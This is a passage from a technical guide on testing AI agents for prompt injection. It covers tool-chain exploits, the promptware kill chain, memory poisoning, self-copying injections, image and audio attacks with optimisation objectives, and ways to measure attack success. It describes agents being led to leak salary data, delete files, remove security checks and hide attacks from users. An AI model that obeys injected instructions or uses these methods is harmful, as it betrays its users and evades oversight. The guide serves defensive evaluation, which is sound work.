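Wu and colleagues used ChainFuzzer to test 20 popular open-source agents, which had 998 tools in total and used GPT-5.1. ChainFuzzer extracted 2,388 candidate chains and found working requests for 2,213 of them. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 agents, and 302 of these needed more than one tool. When they checked 200 of the extracted chains by hand, 183 were entirely correct.

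Much of the difficulty was in getting the agent to follow a chain. On the same 200 chains, the first version of a request worked in 27% of runs, and the repaired version worked in 95%. Without the repairs, ChainFuzzer found only 96 vulnerabilities. A tester who tried each chain with a single request would often have concluded that the application was safe when the request was just badly worded.

The repaired requests show that a chain can work, but not how often an ordinary user would set it off, because they begin as step-by-step instructions and the repairs make them more explicit. Attacks in the user's own message produced 225 of the 365 vulnerabilities. The other 140 came from outside content, the more relevant case for an office assistant with an honest user.

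ChainFuzzer's list of dangerous functions doesn't include sending an email or creating a calendar event. Someone testing the office assistant would have to add those actions before working backwards from them.

### Chains in which every call looks harmless

In sequential tool attack chaining (STAC), the attacker leads an agent through a series of tool calls that each seem harmless, and the harm becomes clear only when the calls are considered together.

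Suppose an attacker wants the office assistant to leak salary figures. A request to email the figures to an outside address would be easy to recognise. The attacker could instead get the assistant to open the salary document, copy some of the figures into a project plan as background, and later create an event that includes that background and invites an outside guest. Each step is normal office work, but the invitation sends the salaries outside the company.

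A safeguard that examines each call separately may approve all three. Catching the attack requires tracing the text in the invitation back to the salary document. The tester needs the same information, so the record of a run should show which tool the assistant called and where the contents of each call came from.

The attacker in a STAC attack may be the user or a stranger who plants text in a document, though the attack is harder for the stranger. Wu and colleagues test both kinds of attacker, and a tester should report results for each separately.

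### Naming stages with the promptware kill chain

Security analysts often divide an attack into a standard series of stages, called a kill chain. *The Promptware Kill Chain* adapts this idea to prompt injections that behave like malware. Its seven stages apply to the office assistant as follows:

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context | The assistant reads a calendar invitation |
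| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse | The assistant accepts a false reason for sharing private data |
| Reconnaissance | The model looks for useful data and tools | The assistant searches the inbox |
| Persistence | The attack survives beyond one use of the model | The assistant saves a false memory |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions over time | The memory makes the assistant check a web page for updates |
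| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other applications or people | The assistant copies the text into a shared document |
| Actions on objective | The attacker achieves the goal | The assistant emails private data to a stranger |

Real attacks can skip or combine stages. For example, if the assistant would forward an email anyway, the attacker has no refusal to overcome. A tester can use the list to look for missing tests, but estimating how likely each stage is to succeed requires measurements like those for the four-stage chain above.

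*The Promptware Kill Chain* covers 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and finds that at least 21 of the attacks went through four or more stages. None of the three cases from 2023 included persistence or lateral movement. Of the twelve from 2024, five included persistence and three included lateral movement. Because these are prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, they show what has become possible but not how common long chains are in real attacks.

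### Memories that act in a later session

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an assistant to save false information or instructions that affect it later. *The Promptware Kill Chain* distinguishes this from a planted document or email, which affects the assistant only when it retrieves that content again. Some assistants load saved memories into every new conversation, so a poisoned memory can affect their responses whatever the user asks about.

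A 2024 demonstration called SpAIware used a web page to plant a memory in ChatGPT that made it keep leaking data in later conversations. In ZombAI, demonstrated the following month, the planted memory made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new instructions from a GitHub page. The attacker could then change what ChatGPT did without another injection.

Testing for memory poisoning requires at least two sessions that share the same memory. In the first, the assistant reads planted text during an ordinary task, and the tester then checks exactly what the assistant saved. The second session starts with an empty conversation and another ordinary request. The tester should also run the second session without the planted memory, because the assistant might behave the same way anyway.

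Testing only one later session may understate an attack's success rate. In the four-stage example, the assistant saves the false memory in 18% of runs, and the memory then has a 50% chance of causing the harmful email in the next session. If each later session carries an independent 50% chance, a saved memory has an 87.5% chance of causing the email at least once in three sessions. The overall success rate then rises from 9% to about 16% without further action by the attacker. The real increase may be smaller, because a memory that fails once may be badly worded and keep failing.

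Testers also have to decide when to count a success. ASPIRE can count a poisoned memory as soon as the target saves it, because the memory could influence later decisions. The tester in the four-stage example counts only the final email. The success rate is 18% under the first rule and 9% under the second, so testers should report which rule they use.

An attack can also persist through changes an agent makes outside its memory. In one ASPIRE test, a comment in a code repository led the agent to add the attacker's login key to the user's account. The key would have given the attacker lasting access to the user's private repositories, even if the user deleted the conversation and all the assistant's memories. Testers should therefore check for any lasting change, including new permissions, scheduled payments and edited files.

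An attack can also be delayed within a single conversation. Some assistants choose their plan before reading untrusted text, so that the text can't change it. An injection can get around this by leaving an instruction that takes effect when the user next says something common, such as "thanks". A test that ends with the assistant's first answer would miss this attack.

### Injections that copy themselves

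A prompt injection can spread from one person's assistant to another's if the first assistant copies it into something the second one reads. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, had found injections that make an assistant copy them this way. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the discovery to 27 June.

CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes OpenAI's explanation of how the search worked. In addition to its usual goals, the attacker model had to get the target to repeat the injection in a public output. The tests focused on tasks with connected services such as email and calendars.

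In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to reply to an email and arrange a training session. The email contained hidden instructions to write in Spanish and to quote the whole message in the reply. The agent did both, so its reply passed the hidden instructions on to the recipient. Writing in Spanish does little harm, but an attacker could spread a more damaging instruction the same way.

Other attacks did damage as well as copying themselves. Cross describes one in which a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In another, the agent removed a security check from a program's build script. A third used several Slack messages to draw an agent gradually away from the user's task, until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

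The email and file attacks worked against research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the attacker was also based on GPT-5.4-mini. In the Slack example, GPT-5.5 was both the attacker and the target.

OpenAI saw these attacks only in simulated tool calls. In its examples, one agent copies an injection, but no second agent reads the copy and passes it on. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件*, quotes OpenAI as saying it published the finding because the type of attack was new, not because of a real incident.

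Researchers had demonstrated self-copying injections before. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes Morris II, a worm from March 2024 that spread between email assistants by adding copies of itself to outgoing messages, and an October 2024 attack that spread between agents working together. OpenAI's finding still matters for automated testing because it shows that an attacker model can find such injections when copying is one of its goals.

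Copying once doesn't mean that an injection will keep spreading. Suppose each copy reaches n other assistants, and each of those has a probability q of copying it again. The expected number of new copies is:

R = n × q

If R stays below 1, the attack eventually dies out. With ten recipients and a q of 0.09, R is 0.9. If q rises to 0.2, R is 2 and the number of copies tends to double at each step. The value of q depends on whether the next assistant reads the message, follows the instruction and preserves enough of the text for it to work again. An assistant that summarises an email might remove the injection by accident, while one that quotes the email in full would preserve the injection.

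To measure how far an injection spreads between assistants, a tester can connect several simulated ones, each with its own user, mailbox and ordinary tasks. The first assistant receives an email containing the injection, and the others receive only what earlier assistants send. The tester then records how many assistants each copy reaches and how many of those pass it on. All the mailboxes must stay inside the simulation, because a successful test could otherwise send the injection to real people.

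OpenAI has added self-copying to the goals GPT-Red uses when it helps train new models, and expects future models to resist such attacks better. According to Cross, outside commentators doubt that training alone will be enough and recommend also limiting which agents can write or send content.

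## Carrying attacks in images, audio, files and screens

Nearly all the attacks described so far reached the model as text. Many applications also accept photos, scanned documents and voice recordings, and some agents operate a computer using screenshots. An attacker can put instructions in any of these, and a safeguard that checks only text may miss them.

### How images, audio and files reach a model

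A vision-language model accepts both images and text. Its image encoder divides each picture into small patches and converts them into visual tokens, which join the text tokens in the context. The model can therefore read words in a picture even if no separate program has converted them to text.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that voice assistants handle sound. Older assistants transcribe the user's speech and give the language model only the transcript. Newer ones use audio-language models, which process the sound directly and can respond to details a transcript would leave out.

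How a file reaches the model depends on the application. When the office assistant opens a scanned contract, its attachment tool might extract the words with optical character recognition (OCR) or pass the page to the model as an image. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared these routes using Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers gave the model 89 documents containing planted instructions to add a marker to its answer or change the answer's format. The model followed the instructions in 71.0% of cases when it read the original text, 41.8% when it read OCR output and 1.1% when it saw the page as an image. A tester therefore needs to know how the application passes each type of file to the model.

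Many computer-use agents, which control a mouse and keyboard, see the screen only through screenshots. Anything drawn on the screen therefore reaches them, but an instruction hidden in a web page's code does not, as Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out in *VPI-Bench*.

A text filter can't check an image or recording unless another program transcribes it. OCR and speech recognition can recover words that a person could read or hear, but some attacks contain no words. Removing an instruction also becomes harder once the encoder has processed the image. In an experiment on 48 documents, Liu and colleagues stopped Qwen from using the tokens at the instruction's position. This blocked every text attack but only reduced the success rate of one image attack from 53.1% to 46.9%, because the encoder had already spread the instruction across the page. A filter would therefore have to remove the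 instruction from the image before the encoder processes it.

### Three kinds of non-text attack

The simplest non-text attack presents a text attack's instruction as words in a picture or as synthetic speech. The attacker only needs somewhere to put the image or recording. An automated tester can draw the text on a blank image or send it to a text-to-speech service.

An attacker can also split an instruction between two media so that neither part looks harmful alone. *Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method in which the attacker puts a mirrored request in an image and explains in the accompanying text how to decode it. Chen and colleagues describe an audio version in which the attacker spells out harmful words letter by letter in a recording and asks the model, in text, to assemble them. A tester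 can generate split attacks by having a language model choose which words to move into the image, write a description for an image generator and rewrite the text to refer to the picture.

A split attack doesn't require access to the model's weights, but the attacker has to control both parts. Someone typing into a chatbot can do this easily. A stranger attacking the office assistant could put both parts in one email, but couldn't count on the employee to supply one of them.

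The remaining kind of attack makes small changes to an image or recording that people can't read or hear as words but that steer the model's output. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, optimise a patch, a rectangular picture on a web page, as follows:

minimise E[L(m(i ⊕ δ), s\*)], subject to ‖δ − δ₀‖∞ ≤ ε

Here m is the model, i is a screenshot, δ is the patch and s\* is the command the attacker wants the model to produce. L measures how far the model is from producing that command, and E averages over screenshots. The constraint keeps each pixel within ε of its value in the starting picture, δ₀. In the experiments, ε was about 32 of the 256 brightness levels, so a person might notice some noise but couldn't read a command in it.

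To solve this, the program needs the model's weights to calculate how changing each pixel affects the output. An attacker without those weights has to optimise the patch on a similar model and hope it also works on the target.

### A multi-turn attack with text and images

Choi and colleagues' own method, MAPA, extends the planners for text conversations to vision-language models. At each turn, an attacker model writes a message. A second model picks out the harmful ideas, turns them into a description for an image generator, and rewrites the message to refer to the image instead. MAPA then tries the original text alone, the original text with the image, and the rewritten text with the image.

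If none of them succeeds, MAPA keeps the reply closest in meaning to the goal. It compares this reply with the previous turn's and with the reply the target gives without the earlier conversation. Depending on the result, it moves on, rewrites the current message or goes back a turn. Each conversation has at most five turns. If the conversation fails, MAPA writes a new plan and starts again, up to three attempts in total.

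The researchers tested MAPA on 60 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table compares it with Chain of Attack, a text-only planner that chooses between turns in a similar way.

| Method | LLaVA-1.6 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 75.0% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Chain of Attack with generated images | 68.3% | 71.7% | 31.7% |
| Chain of Attack, repeated to use about as many queries as MAPA | 83.3% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
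| MAPA | 98.3% | 100% | 91.7% |

Simply adding images made Chain of Attack less effective, especially against Llama, which often recognised the harm in a picture of a bomb or a riot. With an equal number of queries, MAPA's lead against Llama was only four requests out of 60. Against GPT-4o-mini, MAPA succeeded on 88.3% of requests and Chain of Attack on 53.3%, but that comparison did not match the number of queries.

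Images contributed only modestly to MAPA's success. On a smaller set of 30 requests, removing them lowered the average success rate from 88.9% to 82.2%, a difference of two requests per model. This difference may overstate the images' value, because the full version had three tries at each step and the text-only version had one. When Choi and colleagues allowed only one combination and no restarts, the original text alone succeeded on 72.2% of requests, while the rewritten text with an image succeeded on 47.8%. Moving the harmful idea into the image made the text look innocent but the request less clear.

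All four targets are small or old models, and these attacks are jailbreaks by a user, so the results help more with designing a test than with predicting how often a stranger could hijack the office assistant.

### Injections on a computer screen

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested computer-use agents on a virtual computer connected to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. The injections were ordinary text in places where strangers can write, such as forum comments, and the agents read them from screenshots. Pairing nine user tasks with 24 attacker goals, in four versions per pair, gave 864 tests.

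In the main experiment, each test began on the page with the injection, and an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs. The success rate was 42.9% against an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% against OpenAI's Operator. Operator asks the user to confirm risky actions, and the rate rose to 30.9% when the simulated user approved everything.

The researchers then chose 50 high-risk tests and made the agents find the injected page themselves. The attack succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in only 25 of the 50, partly because the agent failed to reach the page in 15 others. Claude Opus 4.5 was better at navigating, and the attack succeeded in 38 of its 46 valid tests, or 83%. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the injection in 25 tests and carried out the attack in the other 25. These tests had worked especially well on earlier agents, so the rates don't describe ordinary use,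 and newer models have since replaced all three. But the results show that an agent can become more vulnerable by becoming more capable.

VPI-Bench tests injections in a wider range of places. Its 306 cases use copies of shopping, travel, news, chat and email sites, with the attacker's text in pop-ups, chat messages or emails. The email cases are closest to the office assistant. In those cases, attacks on agents with full control of a computer succeeded 37.2% of the time when the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.9% when they ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

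Agents limited to a web browser did worse on the shopping, travel and news sites, where attacks succeeded 49.1% to 100% of the time. This is weak evidence about vision, because those agents could also read the injected text in the page's code.

The user's request again made a large difference. Cao and colleagues found that the agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attack in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.7% when the user asked for a summary.

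The AgentHijack experiments tested patches with no readable text. In 600 cases across five openly available models, an agent visited a page with a patch while doing a harmless task. The attacker's goals included copying a private login key and deleting a folder. Liu and colleagues measured three stages:

| Stage | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model's output contains the attacker's command | 84.5% |
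| The agent's program accepts it as an action | 47.0% |
| The command has its intended effect on the computer | 20.3% |

One model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, output the command every time, but the command never took effect, so testing the model alone would have greatly overstated the danger to that agent.

These attacks also had favourable conditions, because the researchers trained each patch on the same model they attacked and every harmless task already required the agent to open a terminal. The patches depended on their exact position as well. In one check, a patch worked in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions. A tester who reports that such a patch failed should say whether it was in the same screen position as in training.

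### Instructions hidden in audio

AudioHijack, the method from Chen and colleagues, alters a recording so that the model's reply contains an instruction from the attacker, which the model may then carry out as if the user had given it. The attacker controls the recording but doesn't know what the user will ask about it. The program therefore optimises each 15-second clip with 100 different user requests and tests it with another 100. It minimises a sum of three terms:

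L = L_adv + α · L_pen + β · L_att

L_adv is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen reply. L_pen is low when the clip sounds like the original recording with a natural echo, so that listeners don't notice the change. L_att is low when the model's attention to the clip is high enough. The loss includes this term because when clips failed on new requests, the model's attention tended to shift from the clip to the user's words. The constants α and β weight the last two terms.

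Across 13 audio-language models, the method's average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% for six kinds of misbehaviour, including refusing the user's request, giving out phishing links and misusing tools. It worked much less well on SpeechGPT, where it produced the intended behaviour 15% to 42% of the time. That model converts sound into only 1,000 different audio tokens, which leaves less room for small adjustments.

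AudioHijack needs a model's weights, but it can still be used against commercial models because many companies publish the weights of those models or of closely related ones. Clips the researchers generated on their own computers made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure run searches, download files and email a user's information to an attacker. A tester should include attacks like these if the office assistant listens to attached voice messages.

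### Does resistance to text attacks carry over to images?

To compare attacks in images with attacks in text, a tester has to deliver the same attack in both. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) did this to evaluate Pictionary, a defence that draws all untrusted text as an image before the model reads it. The study used seven fixed injections on ten models, both in AgentDojo and in a simpler single-document test. The injections never had a higher success rate as images than as text. With GPT-5.4 mini, the rate in the document test fell from 75.0% as text to zero as images, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate on AgentDojo fell from 83.1% to 41.5%.

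The models could usually read the instructions they did not follow. In Liu and colleagues' study of page images, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly transcribed over 90% of the planted instructions to add a marker or change the format, but followed only 37.8% of the marker instructions and 57.8% of the format instructions.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which mostly teaches models to follow instructions in text. When they trained three models to follow harmless instructions in images, the success rate of image attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Training agents to work from screenshots could have a similar effect, so future models may treat text and images more alike.

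Replaying text attacks as images also understates what an attacker could do. The next table shows results from AgentDojo's banking and office environments, where the researchers used reinforcement learning to optimise attacks separately for each medium.

| Target's model | Optimised for text, sent as text | Optimised for text, sent as an image | Optimised for images, sent as an image |
|---|---|---|---|
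| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.8% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 97.8% | 14.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 22.2% | 1.1% | 12.2% |

A larger search further narrowed the gap between text and image attacks for some models. Zhang and colleagues pooled the attacks from two automated methods and 144 hours of work by human experts, then counted a banking scenario as broken if any attack in the pool succeeded. Text attacks broke 100% of scenarios for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and image attacks broke 97.8%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 19.0% and 16.7%. The gap remained large for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 97.6% for text and 9.5% for images.

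The gap between text and image injections also depends on what the injection asks for. Qwen3-VL-8B added the attacker's marker in 73.8% of cases for text and 5.0% for images. It replaced its whole answer with the attacker's phrase in 98.7% of cases for text and 78.0% for images. In a different layout that put the instruction on a separate page, letting the attacker try eight wordings cut the gap for adding a marker from 37.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

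A model that resists an injection in text will usually resist a picture of the same words, but it may still follow an instruction optimised as an image. Exceptions may not show up in overall rates, so a tester should run each injection as both text and an image and count the scenarios in which only the image works.

Resistance to jailbreaks seems to carry over less well. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presented the same harmful requests in different media. Gemini 3 Pro produced harmful content for 6.8% of the requests it understood when they came in a single medium, and for 27.5% when they combined audio, text, and images or video. Zhang and colleagues explain that refusing harmful requests and following instructions are separate behaviours, and that both are weaker for images. Weaker refusal helps jailbreaks, while weaker instruction-following makes injections more likely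 to fail.

### What converted attacks test

A converter is a program that turns a text attack into another medium. It lets a tester reuse a large collection of text attacks and check whether the same words still work as a picture or recording. It can't find attacks that depend on a medium's own properties, such as AgentHijack's patches, and it doesn't search for the most effective layout.

Layout can change the result even when the words stay the same. Liu and colleagues found that increasing the font size from 20 to 32, or the image width from 704 to 1,280 pixels, raised the success rate of one attack on Qwen by more than 25 percentage points. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that appearance also matters for ordinary evidence, since highlighting the answer in an image can change how much a model relies on it. A tester who uses only one font and size may therefore miss a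 weakness.

Conversion can also fail without anyone noticing. Pan and colleagues checked their pictures of text with OCR and their synthetic speech with speech recognition. On the first check, 97.8% of the still images and 98.4% of the plain recordings matched the original words, and the researchers corrected the rest. Only 80.6% of the generated illustrations passed the first check.

Even a correct image may not reach the model in readable form. Zhang and colleagues found that one provider rejected images over 8,000 pixels long and that shrinking a long page could make its text illegible. If the tester counts such cases as failed attacks, the target looks safer than it is.

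Pan and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating success only among inputs that the model understood:

conditional ASR = harmful replies to understood inputs / all understood inputs

If a model understands 40 of 100 converted attacks and 10 of those succeed, the conditional rate is 25% (10 of 40) and the ordinary rate is 10% (10 of 100). Both are useful, and the ordinary rate counts an image the model can't read as a failed attack, since the attacker gains nothing from it.

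Some tools test only the model's reply to a converted attack. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examines PyRIT, an open-source Microsoft toolkit that users can extend to models that accept several media. PyRIT doesn't run an agent's tools or enforce its permissions, so a tester has to connect it to the working application or a simulation to find out whether a picture can make the office assistant send an email.

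### Which combinations are possible

Each new medium multiplies the number of tests. Omni-SafetyBench presents each of 972 harmful requests in 24 forms, for a total of 23,328 tests. An application usually rules out some combinations of medium, source and access tool, because the source must be able to hold the medium and the tool must pass it to the model.

Suppose the office assistant can view images and listen to attached recordings, but its calendar accepts only text and its web tool ignores sound. The possible combinations are:

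| Untrusted source | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email bodies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calendar entries | Yes | No | No |
| Shared documents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web pages | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attachments | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only 10 of the 15 combinations are possible, so there are 40 routes to the four action tools instead of 60. Split attacks add more routes, since an attacker could put one part in a calendar entry and the other in an attached image. This works only if the assistant reads both parts in the same context, so the tester also needs a user request that brings them together, such as a request to prepare for a meeting using its calendar entry and the related emails.

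## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Suppose a calendar entry contains an instruction for the office assistant to email a salary file to a stranger. After the run, the tester has the state of the mailbox, a log of the assistant's tool calls and its written reply to the user. These records can conflict, since the log may contain a call to the email tool even though the tool rejected the address and sent nothing. The measured success rate therefore depends on which record the tester checks and what counts as a success.

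### Three kinds of check

A program can inspect the application's state after the run, for example by looking for a new message in the sent folder. AgentDojo works this way. This check doesn't depend on the assistant's account of its actions, but it detects only the change its author specified. If the assistant puts the salaries into an event and invites the stranger, a program that looks only for an email will record the attack as a failure.

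State checks can also be too strict or too loose about details. When Zhang and colleagues compared text and image attacks, they used AgentDojo's strict rule, which counts a transfer to the wrong account as a failed attack. They also calculated a relaxed rate that counts an attempt at the harmful action as a success even if its details are wrong or incomplete. The strict rate measures how often the attacker gets the intended result, while the relaxed rate better measures how often the agent obeys the attacker.

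Some attacks change only the assistant's answer, so checking the application's state can't detect them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task. Against GPT-5.5, attacks succeeded on 81.4% of tasks where the goal was to change the answer and 28.5% of those where it was to change the application's state. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 40.6% and 7.9%. Checking only the state would have missed most of these successes.

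A rule over tool calls searches the log for a call to a particular tool, often with particular arguments. It works even when the tools are simulated, but a matching call may fail or do no harm. Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 tests, counts any call to one of the attacker's tools as a success. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, used it to test a filter that removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs. The filter lowered the success rate from 68.8% to 16.3%, and they attribute the remaining successes to tools that do nothing harmful. A rule that is too exact can miss a successful attack, such as an email sent to the attacker's intended recipient with one word changed in the subject line.

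A judge model can assess outcomes that have no fixed form, such as whether a summary leaves out an urgent message. It can also miss real successes and count failures as successes. The measured rate is then, on average:

measured ASR = d · s + f · (1 − s)

Here s is the true success rate, d is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of the attempts on each correctly. But the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system. They recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each target and each attack method.

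Failures wrongly counted as successes matter most when the target is robust. If 1% of attacks truly succeed, and the judge detects 90% of successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures, the measured success rate is about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the apparent successes are errors. With so few apparent successes, the tester can check them all by hand. Finding successes that the judge missed requires checking a random sample of the attacks it marked as failures.

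### Combined rules in IPI Arena

IPI Arena combines a program and a judge. The program checks for a tool call with the right arguments, a command, a changed file or a click on a particular button. The judge scores the assistant's final response from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7. One criterion is always whether the response conceals the attack from the user, and another may be whether it gives a false but convincing reason for the action. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 use both checks, seven only the program and two only the judge. A scenario counts as broken only when a single attempt passes every criterion.

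The judge sees the conversation without the attacker's text, so the injection can't instruct the judge directly. Dziemian and colleagues chose the pass mark based on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on their own data.

The concealment criterion greatly affects the results. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the judge, for an overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall rate of 0.5%, and only 23.7% of its harmful actions passed the judge, which implies that it carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is 17 times Claude's when both criteria apply, but about eight times Claude's when only the harmful action counts.

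Concealment is worth testing because a user who learns of an attack can respond to it. But if the office assistant sends the salary file and then tells the user, the stranger still has the file. A tester should therefore report the rate of all harmful actions as well as the rate of those the assistant concealed.

### Did the injection cause the outcome?

An assistant may take the action the attacker wanted for a reason unrelated to the attack. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send the meeting notes to all the guests, and the stranger is on the guest list. The stranger would get the notes even if the invitation contained no injection.

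The tester can check whether the injection caused the action by repeating the same user request without it, as Zhang and colleagues did in their attack-free runs. If the assistant emails the stranger in 12 of 100 runs with the injection and 9 of 100 without it, the injection accounts for at most a small part of the 12%, and the difference could be due to chance.

Another method is to include something in the injection that would not appear otherwise. In one test in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), each injection has a witness word, which almost certainly appears in the answer if the model follows the injection and almost never otherwise. For the office assistant, the tester could use an email address that occurs nowhere else in the test data. A message sent to that address is stronger evidence than a word in the reply, because the assistant might repeat the word while warning the user. Before ASPIRE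 confirms a vulnerability, He and colleagues also require evidence that links the injected text to the outcome.

### Could a real attacker have done it?

A test can also overstate the danger by changing content that no outsider controls. WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, uses copies of Reddit and GitLab. *Heads of Security* points out that most elements on its pages are fixed parts of the interface that an attacker can't modify, such as the button for posting a comment. A search program that could relabel that button might find an attack that always works in the test but is impossible on the real site.

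In the calendar example, a stranger can write the event's title and description but not its creation time, which the calendar adds. The safest check is to deliver the finished attack the ordinary way, as an invitation sent from an outside account to a test mailbox. This also shows whether the calendar shortens or reformats the text.

Testers should also examine what the attack assumes the attacker knows. If the injection gives the exact name of the salary file, the tester should explain how an outsider could have learned it, or report that the attack requires inside information.

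### What a failed attempt shows

As with attack chains, the tester can use signals from each stage to record how far an attempt got:

| Signal | Evidence | Why the attack may go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The planted text enters the model's context | The model ignores the text or recognises the attack |
| Planned | The model's reasoning or reply takes up the attacker's task | The model asks the user for missing details |
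| Called | The log contains the harmful tool call | The details are wrong, or a confirmation step blocks the call |
| Completed | The intended change has taken place | The attack has reached its goal |

Studies differ in what they count as a success. WASP has an intermediate rate, which counts agents that the attack diverts at any point, and an end-to-end rate, which counts only cases where the attacker's goal is completed. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the intermediate rate to be cautious, so its success rates of 36.1% to 61.1% for an undefended agent on the Reddit copy are not comparable with end-to-end rates.

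If the agent never reads the planted text, the attempt doesn't show how the agent would respond to it. One of WASP's tasks asks the agent to comment on a reported software problem, saying that the team is working on it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that the agent can do this without reading the problem's description, which contains the injection. The researchers rewrote the task so that the correct comment depends on the description.

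Attacks can also fail because the agent lacks information. In Zhang and colleagues' trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, no attack succeeded under the default instructions. In the records, the agent often put off financial actions because the request left out necessary details. A developer who saw only the success rate might have concluded that the model had recognised the attacks. The researchers then added an instruction telling the agent that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification.

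Limits in the testing program can have a similar effect. *Heads of Security* stops any run that exceeds 12,288 tokens and scores both the user's task and the attacker's goal as failed, though some of those attacks might have succeeded later. The tester should report such runs separately.

Even when the assistant reads the attack text and ignores it, an attack through the same path may still succeed with different wording, or with the same wording on another day.

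### Repeated attempts and ASR@k

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same attack can fail on one run and succeed on the next. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, and many failed. Syros and colleagues ran a selection of MUZZLE's confirmed attacks ten times each, and 86.7% of the runs succeeded.

ASR@k allows for this, because one success in k attempts is enough to count a scenario as broken. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the probability of breaking a scenario is:

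P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Two assistants with the same attack success rate per attempt can have very different values of ASR@k. Suppose each attack attempt on assistant A has a 3% chance of succeeding in every scenario, while attacks on assistant B always succeed in 3% of scenarios and never succeed in the rest.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR by attempt | 3% | 3% |
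| ASR@10 | 26% | 3% |
| ASR@100 | 95% | 3% |

A tester who reports only the 3% hides the difference between A and B. B's developer can concentrate on a few weak scenarios, while A's developer has to deal with a small weakness in every scenario, and an attacker who can keep trying will almost always get through.

Real results usually fall between A and B. In the IPI Arena competition, people made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 13, or 35%, which suggests that the weaknesses were concentrated in some scenarios. The calculation is approximate because participants chose which scenarios to attack.

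Chouldechova and colleagues use the same formula to criticise a study in which a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival, GCG, on 31%. The study allowed Generation Exploitation 392 responses per request and GCG only one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

They also sent Llama 2 7B the unmodified harmful requests from another study 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers more random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that other study had reached 88% with about 50 tries, although that study used a different judge. Any attack that gets many attempts therefore needs to be compared with simply repeating the unmodified request.

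*BrowseSafe++* shows why this baseline matters for injections. A single try of the original injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 2.05% against Sonnet 5. After up to 64 attempts with adaptation, the rates were 65.2% and 30.7%. If the single-try rates are the true averages, repeating the original injections 64 times could have succeeded on at most about 27% of tasks against GPT-5.5, so adaptation must have helped. Against Sonnet 5, repetition alone could have succeeded on up to 73%, so the result doesn't show how much adaptation contributed.

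Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose every attack fails, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes. If its errors are independent, it will report at least one success within 100 attempts in about 63% of scenarios. The tester should therefore confirm a success with another check before counting the scenario as broken. Rerunning the attack shows how reliable it is, but one failed rerun doesn't prove that the first success was an error.

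### What a single run misses

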